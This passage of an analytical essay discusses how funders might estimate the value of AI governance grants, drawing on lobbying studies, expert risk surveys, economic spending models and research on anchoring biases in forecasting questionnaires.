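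For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists followed what happened to 98 issues on which people were lobbying in Washington. They sampled the issues to avoid studying only famous fights. About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. Sampling kept the researchers from picking winnable fights, but the lobbyists could still have chosen them. The weak link between resources and success may mean that money had little effect, that rich groups cancelled each other out, or that they spent most on the hardest cases.

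*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2016) deals with the problem by modelling how lobbyists decide what to spend. Kang collected all federal energy legislation from 2007 and 2008, along with the energy sector's lobbying. In the model, each player stands to gain or lose a different amount from a policy and chooses its spending accordingly. Kang can therefore estimate a policy's initial chance separately from its chance after everyone has lobbied.

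On average, the chances with and without lobbying differ by only 0.05 percentage points. Kang's *Lobbying for Power* attributes this to the small effect of each extra dollar and the tendency of opposing interests to cancel out. The firms' average return on lobbying was still over 130%, because energy policies are worth so much to them. If $1 million of lobbying adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of a policy worth $5 billion, the expected benefit is $2.5 million. Similarly, a grant could be worthwhile even if it raises a proposal's chance of implementation by too little for any expert to notice.

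These results depend on the model being right, and they cover only bills that already exist. Kang (2015), in a summary for the London School of Economics, notes that lobbying may also influence which policies Congress discusses in the first place. Much AI governance work happens at that stage, when a few researchers draft a proposal that no legislator has yet thought of. Kang's estimate of 0.05 points doesn't measure the effect of that work.

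Lobbying seems to have mattered much more on one prominent bill, the Waxman–Markey climate bill, which Congress considered in 2009 and 2010. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode used a prediction market on the bill to estimate how much its passage would change each firm's value, then compared this with the firm's lobbying spending. According to a summary from EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing by up to 12 percentage points. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports a fall from 55% to 42%.

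Every firm faced the same bill, so their spending can't have differed because some bills were easier to pass or block than others. The estimate of lobbying's total effect still comes from a model, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the Waxman–Markey bill without lobbying. Meng and Rode also found that lobbying had diminishing returns, and that firms expecting to lose from the bill were better at lowering its chances than firms expecting to gain were at raising them. This is discouraging for funders who want new duties for AI companies, since their opponents are the ones who expect to lose.

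The invented reporting law had a funding gain of 20 points from $1 million. If it were a national law with organised opponents, the grant's effect would have to be larger than the net effect of all the lobbying on Waxman–Markey, and 400 times Kang's average. A gain that large is easier to believe for a state bill that the industry has hardly noticed, or for one that is missing something cheap.

### Spending on both sides of AI policy

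AI companies have noticed most bills about frontier models. Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill* reported in early 2026 that Meta had spent $6.5 million on lobbying and Google $3.35 million. These totals probably cover other subjects as well as AI. Larger sums have gone into elections through super PACs, committees that can spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The biggest of these, Leading the Future, opposes much AI regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By mid-October 2026, the group and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million and had just over $20 million in cash. It reported no new donations in the third quarter, and Brockman had withdrawn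 a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff protested.

Groups that favour regulation were spending too. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million, and Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a California legislator who has long campaigned for AI safety laws.

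Hashim and Irwin think voters' demand for regulation has defeated Leading the Future and that no amount of money could have overcome it, but the group's record doesn't settle whether they are right. Leading the Future's largest known target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law, and it spent $8.2 million to keep him out of Congress. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The spending was a success if measured by election results, but probably a failure if measured by policy.

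Most of the $4.65 million in Leading the Future's most recent disclosure went to races that were never close. The group could report a high success rate in those races without having changed any results. A funder should be equally wary when an advocacy group reports how many of the laws it supported passed.

Spending by one side can also provoke the other. Hashim and Irwin write that Leading the Future's founders underestimated how much AI safety money would come in to oppose them. A campaign for a reporting law could prompt industry to oppose a bill it would otherwise have let through. The estimated probability of implementation with funding has to account for that response.

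### From the base rate to the effect of a grant

Suppose an expert is judging a state bill on accident reporting, with a deadline at the end of 2028. The expert starts from the 9.5% rate for bills affecting private-sector AI. Two sessions would raise this to 18%, but some obstacles will remain in the second year, so the expert estimates 15%.

The expert then considers this particular bill. Its sponsor chairs the committee that will hear it. Frontier developers must already report incidents in California and New York, so another state's rule would add little to their burden. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* adds that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar efforts. However, a law can pass in time and still bind nobody by the deadline, as the Illinois audits will begin only in 2028. The expert settles on a baseline of 30%, though people who adjust from a starting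 figure often adjust too little.

The other 70% is where a grant could help, so the expert should ask why the bill would fail. Perhaps the governor or the legislature's leaders stop it in 30 of every 100 possible futures, and it runs out of time or meets some other accident in 16. In the remaining 24, it dies in committee because nobody can answer the industry's technical objections. The campaign has an organiser but no lawyer who understands AI, and the grant would pay for one. The funding gain is then:

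chance that the missing thing decides the outcome × chance that the grant supplies it in time × chance that the bill survives the remaining steps

If a lawyer would rescue the bill in a third of those 24 futures, and half of the rescued bills would later fail, the gain is 24% × ⅓ × ½ = 4 percentage points. The probability with funding is then 34%, without accounting for other donors who might hire the lawyer or opponents who might hire more lawyers of their own. If the campaign already had a good lawyer, a second one would add much less, though the application might look just as impressive.

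This method also shows what a large estimate implies. A grant that raises a law's chances from 40% to 60% must make the law succeed in a third of the futures in which it would otherwise have failed. An expert who gives those numbers should be able to describe what would go wrong in those futures and how the money would prevent it.

The inspection treaty has no useful base rate. The nearest forecast is the workshop's 16% for a US–China treaty on transparency, which would demand less of governments and had until 2030. An expert might keep the 2% baseline and estimate the chance that the grant would remove a deciding obstacle. Suppose the grant pays engineers to develop a way of inspecting data centres without exposing company secrets. Suppose also that the lack of such a method would be the deciding obstacle in 5% of futures, that the engineers would have a 20% chance of finding one in time,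 and that governments would then bring the treaty into force half the time. The grant would raise the treaty's chance by 0.5 percentage points. With the treaty worth 15 units and the law 1 unit, the treaty grant is worth 0.075 units and the law grant 0.04. But if the method would be decisive in only 2% of futures, the treaty grant is worth 0.03 units, less than the law grant. A diplomat's most useful estimate is therefore the chance that governments will want the treaty and be held back only by the lack of a way to check compliance.

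## What an implemented proposal would be worth

In the running example, the reporting law was worth 1 unit and the inspection treaty 15, but those values were only illustrations. To estimate real ones, a funder can ask experts how likely some harm is with the proposal in force and without it, then multiply the difference by the size of the harm:

value if implemented = (chance of harm without the proposal − chance of harm with it) × size of the harm

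The two probabilities must cover the same period and differ only because of the proposal.

### A worked example on epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots. It asked how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert forecast was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

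The estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their most advanced models private and stopped users from tricking the models into giving dangerous help, and major economies required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

Together, the measures cut the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points. If every such epidemic killed 100,000 people, the measures would save an average of 850 lives a year (0.0085 × 100,000). But 100,000 was the minimum death toll, and if these epidemics kill a million people on average, the measures would save 8,500 lives a year. The funder therefore also needs an estimate of the average death toll.

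The funder should then allow for the chance that AI never gives non-experts this ability. If there is a 40% chance that AI does give it to them, and the measures achieve nothing otherwise, the expected number of lives saved falls from 8,500 to 3,400. A grant for the screening law alone would save even fewer, particularly if the AI companies' own safeguards already worked well.

These inputs can go out of date quickly. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, but didn't expect that to happen until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched such a team by April 2025, so a funder who used the 0.3% baseline would probably undervalue the safeguards.

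### Six nuclear policies at two budgets

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) came closer to using the whole formula. The researchers surveyed 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. They asked for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and how each of six general policies would change that chance. They also asked how likely each policy was to be implemented, both unconditionally and if a non-profit team received $500 million to pursue it.

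One of the six is an AI governance proposal with human forecasts at more than one budget, which such proposals generally lack. Under it, the five official nuclear powers would agree on how to assess the risks of AI in their nuclear command systems, and would suspend high-risk uses.

Respondents had to count only a policy's effects and ignore anything its adoption would merely reveal, such as better relations between the United States and Russia.

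The table gives the experts' median answers. Their median estimate of the overall risk was 5%.

| Policy | Share of risk removed | Reduction in risk | Chance without the grant | Chance with $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis line between leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 0.85 points | 15% | 25% |
| Each nuclear-armed state reviews how it might launch by mistake | 20% | 0.5 points | 15% | 30% |
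| Limits on AI in nuclear command | 20% | 0.5 points | 20% | 30% |
| US president can no longer order a launch alone | 10% | 0.1 points | 10% | 20% |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the test ban treaty | 10% | 0.05 points | 6.5% | 10% |
| Treaty ending production of material for weapons | 9% | 0.01 points | 5% | 6.5% |

The ranking of the proposals depends on how a funder multiplies these answers. If the funder uses the reduction in points, $500 million for the crisis line lowers the risk by 0.085 points (0.10 × 0.85), compared with 0.075 for the launch reviews. If the funder uses the share of risk removed, the reviews rank higher, removing 3% of the risk compared with 2.5% for the crisis line. Williams and colleagues also report the median ratio between each respondent's two implementation forecasts, which was 1.4 for the crisis line and 1.5 for the reviews. Applying those ratios to the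 15% baseline raises the chance of implementation by 6 points for the crisis line and 7.5 for the reviews, and each grant then removes 1.5% of the risk.

The rankings conflict because multiplying medians doesn't give the median of the products. The treaty on weapons material is an extreme case. Multiplying its medians, 9% of a 5% risk, gives a reduction of 0.45 percentage points, but the experts' median reduction was 0.01. To avoid this, a funder should run the whole formula on each expert's answers and then combine the results.

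The experts' figures imply that the grant for the crisis line would save at least 8,500 lives, at about $59,000 each. The superforecasters' medians imply 800 lives at $625,000 each. But Williams and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, because a nuclear war could kill far more than 10 million people and preventing the worst wars may account for much of a policy's value. The calculation also combines forecasts for different periods, since experts judged each policy's effect as if work on it began immediately, but the implementation forecasts allowed three more years.

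A proposal's value also depends on which others take effect. The median estimates for the six policies, taken separately, add up to a 94% reduction in risk, but the median expert thought all six together would remove only half of it. Some respondents expected harm. For example, 8% of experts thought that ending the US president's sole authority to order a launch would increase the risk, partly by slowing the response to a crisis.

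### Twenty-four AI risks before and after mitigation

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi survey of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. They estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. The experts made separate estimates for "business as usual" and for a world with "pragmatic mitigations".

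| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that people didn't intend | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition to build AI quickly | 16.6% | 7% |

Even with mitigations, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. A funder can't credit any of these reductions to a particular law, because Saeri and colleagues defined the mitigations only as pragmatic and cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. They also didn't ask the experts which measures would work or what those measures would cost. The largest risks had the most room to fall, so a big reduction doesn't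 necessarily mean a risk is easy to address.

Adding up the reductions would count some catastrophes twice, since an AI that helped someone make a bioweapon could belong in either of the first two rows. The definition of catastrophe also covers harms of very different sizes. If a life is worth $10 million, a typical figure for US government agencies, a million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion, or 100 times the financial threshold. Reducing the chance of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points could therefore be worth $10 billion or $1 trillion, depending on the catastrophe.

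In an earlier survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate how far they agreed that each of 27 specific measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, 70–91% agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective. That is encouraging for the reporting law but, like the agreement scores in GovAI's survey, it doesn't show how large the benefit would be. The survey also assumed that laws would require the measures, companies would carry them out well and competent regulators would oversee them. A funder that expects weaker enforcement would need to lower its estimate of the law's value.

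### Jones's model of how much to spend

Economists have asked a broader question, how much society should spend on reducing AI risk, and their answer depends on the same missing quantity. In the model that Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, sets out, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. They choose the spending x that maximises

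u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here y is income, u is the benefit people get from consumption, V is the value of their remaining lives and β discounts the future. The chance of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, N is the number of people and α is how effective their spending is.

In Jones's baseline case, extinction has a 1% chance of happening in about ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Valuing a life at $10 million and ignoring future generations, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year until the danger passes. The best amount falls to 7.2% if a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk, and to zero if spending is one-fifth as effective as in the baseline.

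Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP, but in 33.1% of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Jones chose the range for how effective spending might be without evidence from actual safety programmes. The model also can't represent spending that backfires. One commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* feared that a sudden $100 billion a year might backfire.

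The published percentages appear too high. Jones calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% a year for ten years costs 158% of a year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The model apparently counts ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost. If it counted all ten years, the baseline answer would be to spend nothing, and spending a year's GDP would have to remove about 80% of the removable risk before any spending was worthwhile.

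A simpler calculation in the same paper avoids this problem. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. At the same value per life, averting one micro-doom is worth about $3.4 billion to 340 million Americans. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, the first $1 billion of spending averts only about 0.11 micro-dooms, worth less than $400 million. But if a well-chosen $1 million grant averts a thousandth of a micro-doom, its benefit is worth $3.4 million.

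Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption each year, even if the risk of doom is near the bottom of the range that AI experts give. However, that figure is for guaranteeing a good outcome, which no grant can do.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Estimates of the overall risk vary widely. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5%, but the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

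The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore such numbers. They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can use records of past accidents, but extinction caused by AI has no comparable record. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids partly from physics, but nobody has a similar theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. The only remaining justification is the forecaster's record on other questions.

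Narayanan and Kapoor think a good forecasting record is weak evidence that someone can predict rare disasters. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true chance of every event but never gives an answer below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, you would need about 100 million forecasts for a 95% chance of showing that this person is worse than a perfect forecaster. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to join the communities that forecast it.

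They object to basing public policy on these estimates because a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify doing so. They accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers, which would include a foundation choosing grants. But their doubts about the evidence apply equally to a foundation, and the legislators it lobbies will need better reasons than its experts' probabilities.

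A funder that refuses to use numbers still has to choose between the law and the treaty, and its choice implies a view about their relative value. Williams and colleagues defend numbers partly because words hide disagreement. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, US military chiefs put the chance of success at 30% but described it to President Kennedy as "a fair chance". Kennedy reportedly took that to mean the odds were good.

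The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) found extraordinary uncertainty in its forecasts and traced it mainly to disagreement about how nuclear crises escalate. It still described forecasting as useful for developing policies to reduce the risk. A funder could likewise examine experts' disagreement about AI to find out which belief leads them to value a treaty differently.

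Evidence can also narrow the range of some estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomised trial of how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. After respondents saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together. Seeing the other forecasts might have been enough to cause this. Also, no trial can measure the chance of extinction as directly as this one measured AI's help to novices.

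One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's article objected to the probabilities on different grounds, arguing that nobody can define a world without any mitigation because companies make AI controllable partly because customers want it. This is a problem for Jones's δ₀, but less so for a funder, who only has to compare what they expect to happen with and without one more law.

### When the level of risk cancels out

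A funder can often rank proposals without knowing the overall level of risk. Suppose the reporting law would remove 0.4% of the risk of extinction from AI, and the treaty 6%. With the original funding gains of 20 and 2 points, $1 million spent on the law removes 0.08% of the risk, and the same amount spent on the treaty removes 0.12%. The grants avert 8 and 12 micro-dooms if the risk is 1%, and 80 and 120 if it is 10%, so the treaty grant is one and a half times as good in both cases.

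This no longer works when proposals address different risks. Suppose another $1 million campaign would add 5 percentage points to the chance that the epidemic measures are implemented, and that the measures would save 8,500 lives a year for ten years. The grant would then save an expected 4,250 lives. Assuming a world population of 8 billion, the treaty grant saves more only if the risk of extinction is above about 0.044%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, the median superforecaster put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and at that risk the treaty grant would save nearly nine times as many lives in expectation. But a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero, and on many of those forecasts the epidemic campaign would be the better choice.

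Even for a single risk, the level of risk matters if it affects what a grant can achieve. An expert who puts extinction at 50% because they believe nobody could control a superintelligent AI may think a reporting law would make no difference. The pace of AI progress could also affect the danger and governments' willingness to act. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute report based on a May and June 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 2% chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid.

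Suppose slow and rapid progress are equally likely, and the risk averages 6% but is 10% if progress is rapid. Suppose also that a treaty would remove 6% of the risk, and that the treaty grant adds 4 percentage points to the chance of a treaty if progress is rapid but nothing if it is slow. The grant then reduces the risk by 120 in a million (0.5 × 0.04 × 0.10 × 0.06). Multiplying the average gain of 2 points by the average risk and the 6% reduction gives 72 in a million, which is too low because the grant helps only when the risk is higher. If the law's grant adds 20 points to its chance of passing in either case, it reduces the risk by 48 in a million. The treaty grant therefore reduces the risk 2.5 times as much as the law's grant, rather than 1.5 times as much, as calculated from the averages.

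The level of risk also matters when a proposal has costs of its own. At $3.4 billion per micro-doom, a treaty that cost Americans $100 billion would be worth having only if the risk of extinction were above about 0.05%. For a reporting law that cost them $1 billion, the threshold would be about 0.007%. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, which would usually favour cheap measures like the law. Another reader replied that policies should also help if the risk is high. At a risk of 10%, the treaty would be worth about $20 trillion and the law $1.4 trillion.

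## Anchoring and other effects of how the question is put

The estimated gain from extra funding is a small difference between two guesses, and minor changes to a questionnaire can shift a guess by more than a typical grant would. The best-studied cause of these shifts is anchoring, people's tendency to keep an estimate too close to a number they have just considered.

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, demonstrated anchoring with a wheel of fortune. They spun the wheel in front of volunteers, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. A 55-point difference in an irrelevant number shifted the median estimate by 20 points, or 36% of that difference. Paying people for accuracy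 didn't reduce the effect.

Anchoring has held up when other researchers repeated the experiments, unlike some famous findings in psychology. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, and ten of the effects replicated consistently. According to *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, which went back to the raw results, anchoring was larger than in the original study, while almost all the other effects were smaller. People told that Chicago has more than 200,000 inhabitants guessed 1.03 million on average, and people told that it has fewer than 5 million guessed 3 million. Both statements were true, so even accurate information can act as an anchor.

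*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results and puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations. The effect remains large after a correction for unpublished studies that failed to find it. If experts' forecasts for a law had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average effect would shift a forecast by about 12 points. An expert who has followed a bill for years is probably harder to sway than someone guessing the population of Chicago. The effect is also weak or absent when people see a number in passing without comparing anything to it. *Anchoring in Economics* covers 53 studies of what people would pay for things and finds a moderate effect, smaller than early experiments suggested.

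### Where anchors enter a grant questionnaire

The baseline probability is the most obvious anchor, since experts have often just written it down. The funder might also show them a base rate, such as the 9.5% of state bills on private-sector AI that became law in 2025. This is sensible because experts should use a relevant base rate, but the funder then can't treat a cluster of answers near 9.5% as independent support for that figure.

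Instructions often include an example answer, which could be an anchor too. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, tested this with 106 researchers and practitioners, who predicted the results of three randomised trials of development programmes. One trial tested whether home visits in Mozambique led more families to get HIV tests. The experiment was a pilot for a website that would collect such predictions systematically, as DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) had argued for in *Predict science to improve science*.

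Some forecasters saw an example with an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and others saw one with 0.3. Their forecasts averaged 0.16 and 0.17 respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. Given the margin of error, the example might still have moved forecasts by up to about a quarter of the gap between 0.1 and 0.3, but probably not by the 36% seen with the wheel. Whether people answered in standard deviations or ordinary units made no detectable difference either, nor did whether they typed a number or used a slider.

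The width of the slider mattered much more. Forecasts averaged 0.12 when it ran from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0.21 when it ran from −1 to 1. Only one person chose the narrow slider's maximum, so the lower average wasn't just due to high answers being cut off. Forecasters may have taken the range as a hint about plausible results, or anchored on its ends. A funder should let experts type their answers, or at least give every proposal the same slider.

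The order of funding levels can have a similar effect. Experts asked about $0, then $250,000, then $1 million work upwards from their lowest answer, while those asked in the reverse order work downwards from their highest. Seeing all three amounts together can also pull the middle answer towards the midpoint of the other two, as may have happened in FutureSearch's forecasts. Using an AI forecaster doesn't reliably avoid these biases. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) tested 20 preregistered hypotheses in five experiments and found that asking a model for several estimates doesn't consistently remove its biases.

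The amount an applicant requests is harder to ignore because the applicant chose it for a purpose, as prosecutors do when they demand long sentences. *Anchoring effect* describes a study in which prosecutors' demands influenced trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience. An expert who knows that a campaign asked for $2 million may see $500,000 as a quarter of what it needs, but the same amount would look generous if the campaign had asked for $400,000. Asking about the same amounts for every applicant weakens this anchor, though the request can also contain information about costs.

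Another expert's answer can also be an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group about 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each quantity, the group gave values that they thought had a 10% or 90% chance of being too high. A second group saw the first group's median answers and gave the odds that each was too high or too low. If the two groups had agreed, the second would have given odds of 9 to 1, but its median was 3 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the second group anchored on the value they saw or on even odds.

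The second group was closer to the truth. Events the first group had given a 10% chance happened 24% of the time, while events the second group gave an average chance of 34% happened 26% of the time. Showing experts a colleague's figure can therefore improve a forecast, but it also makes later agreement weaker evidence, and this applies to most Delphi surveys.

### Why a difference suffers more than a level

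Suppose an expert believes that a law has a 5% chance of passing without a grant and a 9% chance with one. The expert writes 5% for the first, then adjusts too little and writes 6% for the second. The funded probability is too low by a third, but the gain from funding is too low by three quarters, at 1 point instead of 4. The difference between these two errors is larger at higher probabilities. If the expert believes 40% and 44% but writes 40% and 41%, the funded probability is too low by only 7%, while the gain is still too low by three quarters.

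Payments for accuracy would hardly discourage this mistake. Under the rule that pays $100 × (1 − squared error), writing 6% instead of 9% costs the expert an average of nine cents ($100 × 0.03²). A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record of predicting whether laws pass and still be useless for estimating the gains from extra funding.

If every expert adjusts a quarter of the way for every proposal, the proposals' gains all shrink by the same factor and their ranking stays the same, but the funder would still undervalue governance grants compared with other uses of its money. In practice, the adjustment probably varies, because experts think harder about some proposals than others.

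The opposite error is also possible. Experts who see two boxes side by side may assume that the answers should differ, and one who thinks a grant would change nothing may worry that writing 5% twice looks lazy or rude. Suppose 15 of 20 experts expect no gain and the other five expect a gain of 4 percentage points. Their average expected gain is 1 point. If the 15 each report a 1-point gain instead of none, the average rises to 1.75 points.

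Anchoring makes the estimated gain too small and politeness makes it too large, so a funder that uses only one layout can't tell which way its figures are wrong. A small gain may also reflect an expert's sincere doubt that money helps, rather than anchoring. To check for politeness, the funder could include a grant that cannot work, such as one that would arrive after the deadline. If experts report an average gain of 1 point from that grant, they are probably adding about as much to their estimates for some of the real grants.

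### Grant size, small chances and long chains

Experts may respond to the idea of a campaign and pay little attention to its budget. One of the trials in DellaVigna and colleagues' pilot gave poor households cash, cash and an asset, or cash, an asset and nutritional support. On average, forecasters expected the three packages to raise food consumption by 0.19, 0.20 and 0.21 standard deviations, so they expected the two extra kinds of help to add only 0.02. They might have been right that most of the benefit comes from the cash, but the extra effect they predicted depended on whether they answered on a narrow or a wide slider. The predicted advantage of the full package over cash alone was zero on the narrow slider and 0.06 on the wide one. For health consumption, it was 0.02 and 0.08. Each group had at most 37 people, so part of the difference between sliders may be chance.

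In a grant questionnaire, an expert's insensitivity to the size of the grant looks the same as diminishing returns. If an expert predicts a gain of 5 points from $100,000 and 6 points from $1 million, the smaller grant appears more than eight times as effective per dollar. A funder who believes this will spread its money thinly over many campaigns. But the expert may only have meant that the campaign was promising and that "about 5 points" seemed a reasonable gain. Asking different experts about different amounts would show whether the amount affects their forecasts when each expert sees only one.

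Rounding to whole percentages distorts forecasts most when the chances are very small. An expert who thinks a grant would raise the chance of a treaty from 0.1% to 0.4% may write 1% for both, which implies no gain. Averaging many experts' answers doesn't help if none of them will write a number below 1%.

Changing the format can change such answers enormously. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which the institute asked college graduates from the general public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they completed the phrase "1 in X" after seeing the odds of events such as being struck by lightning. The examples may have caused much of the drop, since some were tiny probabilities that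 could act as anchors. Experts may be less affected, because they are more likely to have a figure in mind already.

Breaking a proposal into steps usually lowers its estimated chance of success, because people tend to overestimate the chance of a chain of events when they judge it as a whole. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel that Tversky and Kahneman describe, most people would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red than on drawing one once from a bag that was half red. The seven draws have a 48% chance. People apparently start from 90% and adjust too little. An expert may make the same mistake about a treaty that must pass seven stages and is likely to pass each one.

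Multiplying the steps' probabilities corrects this error but can introduce another. If an expert writes 90% for each of six steps that are really 97% likely, the total comes to 53% instead of 83%. One person who worked on ControlAI's estimate dropped a step-by-step calculation over this kind of worry. Underestimating the steps also lowers the estimated gain from funding. A grant that makes one step 10 points more likely adds 8.6 points to the total if the other five steps are each 97% likely, but only 5.9 if they are each put at 90%. The total will also be too low if experts forget that clearing one step makes the next more likely.

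When a proposal could succeed by several routes, people tend to underestimate its chances instead. People also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was only 10% red, although that bet had a 52% chance of winning. Experts may therefore underestimate the chance of a reporting duty that could come from a statute, a regulator or a court settlement if they judge it as a whole. If a funder lists the routes for one proposal and the obstacles for another, its ranking may reflect differences in the questions rather than in the proposals.

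A survey of AI researchers may show this effect. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 when AI would be able to match people at everything. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that they could do so for every *occupation* only by 2116. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had predicted when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, and had thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Considering difficult cases one by one may have led them to give a later date. The questions also differed in other ways, and Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap.

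They also randomly assigned respondents to one of two questions about dates. People who gave the chance of success by certain years implied a 50% chance of reaching the "every task" milestone within 34 years. People who gave the year in which the chance would reach certain levels implied 17 years. Forecasters could therefore give incompatible answers about a law when asked "How likely is this by the end of 2028?" and "When will this be 50% likely?", so a funder should use the same form of question for forecasts with and without the grant.

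### The dispute over the expert panel's three scenarios

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published early results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

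Bouchard objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents had no option for less progress, so the list might have anchored them to expect a lot. One of the report's authors replied that respondents only had to choose the "best matching" scenario, which covered slower progress too, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the software part of the scenario no longer looks ambitious.

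But even a scenario that turns out to be realistic can have influenced people's answers. Bouchard argued that the institute would have to compare at least two versions of a question to detect such an influence. The author agreed that framing matters and said LEAP was including tests of it.

A second objection was easier to settle, because the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. The experts had therefore predicted shares of a vote, which the institute reported as probabilities. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, shows how much the two can differ. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if it happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 36% (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2). If the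 expert instead expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, the best forecast of the vote share is 36% under a scoring rule based on squared error and 20% under one based on absolute error.

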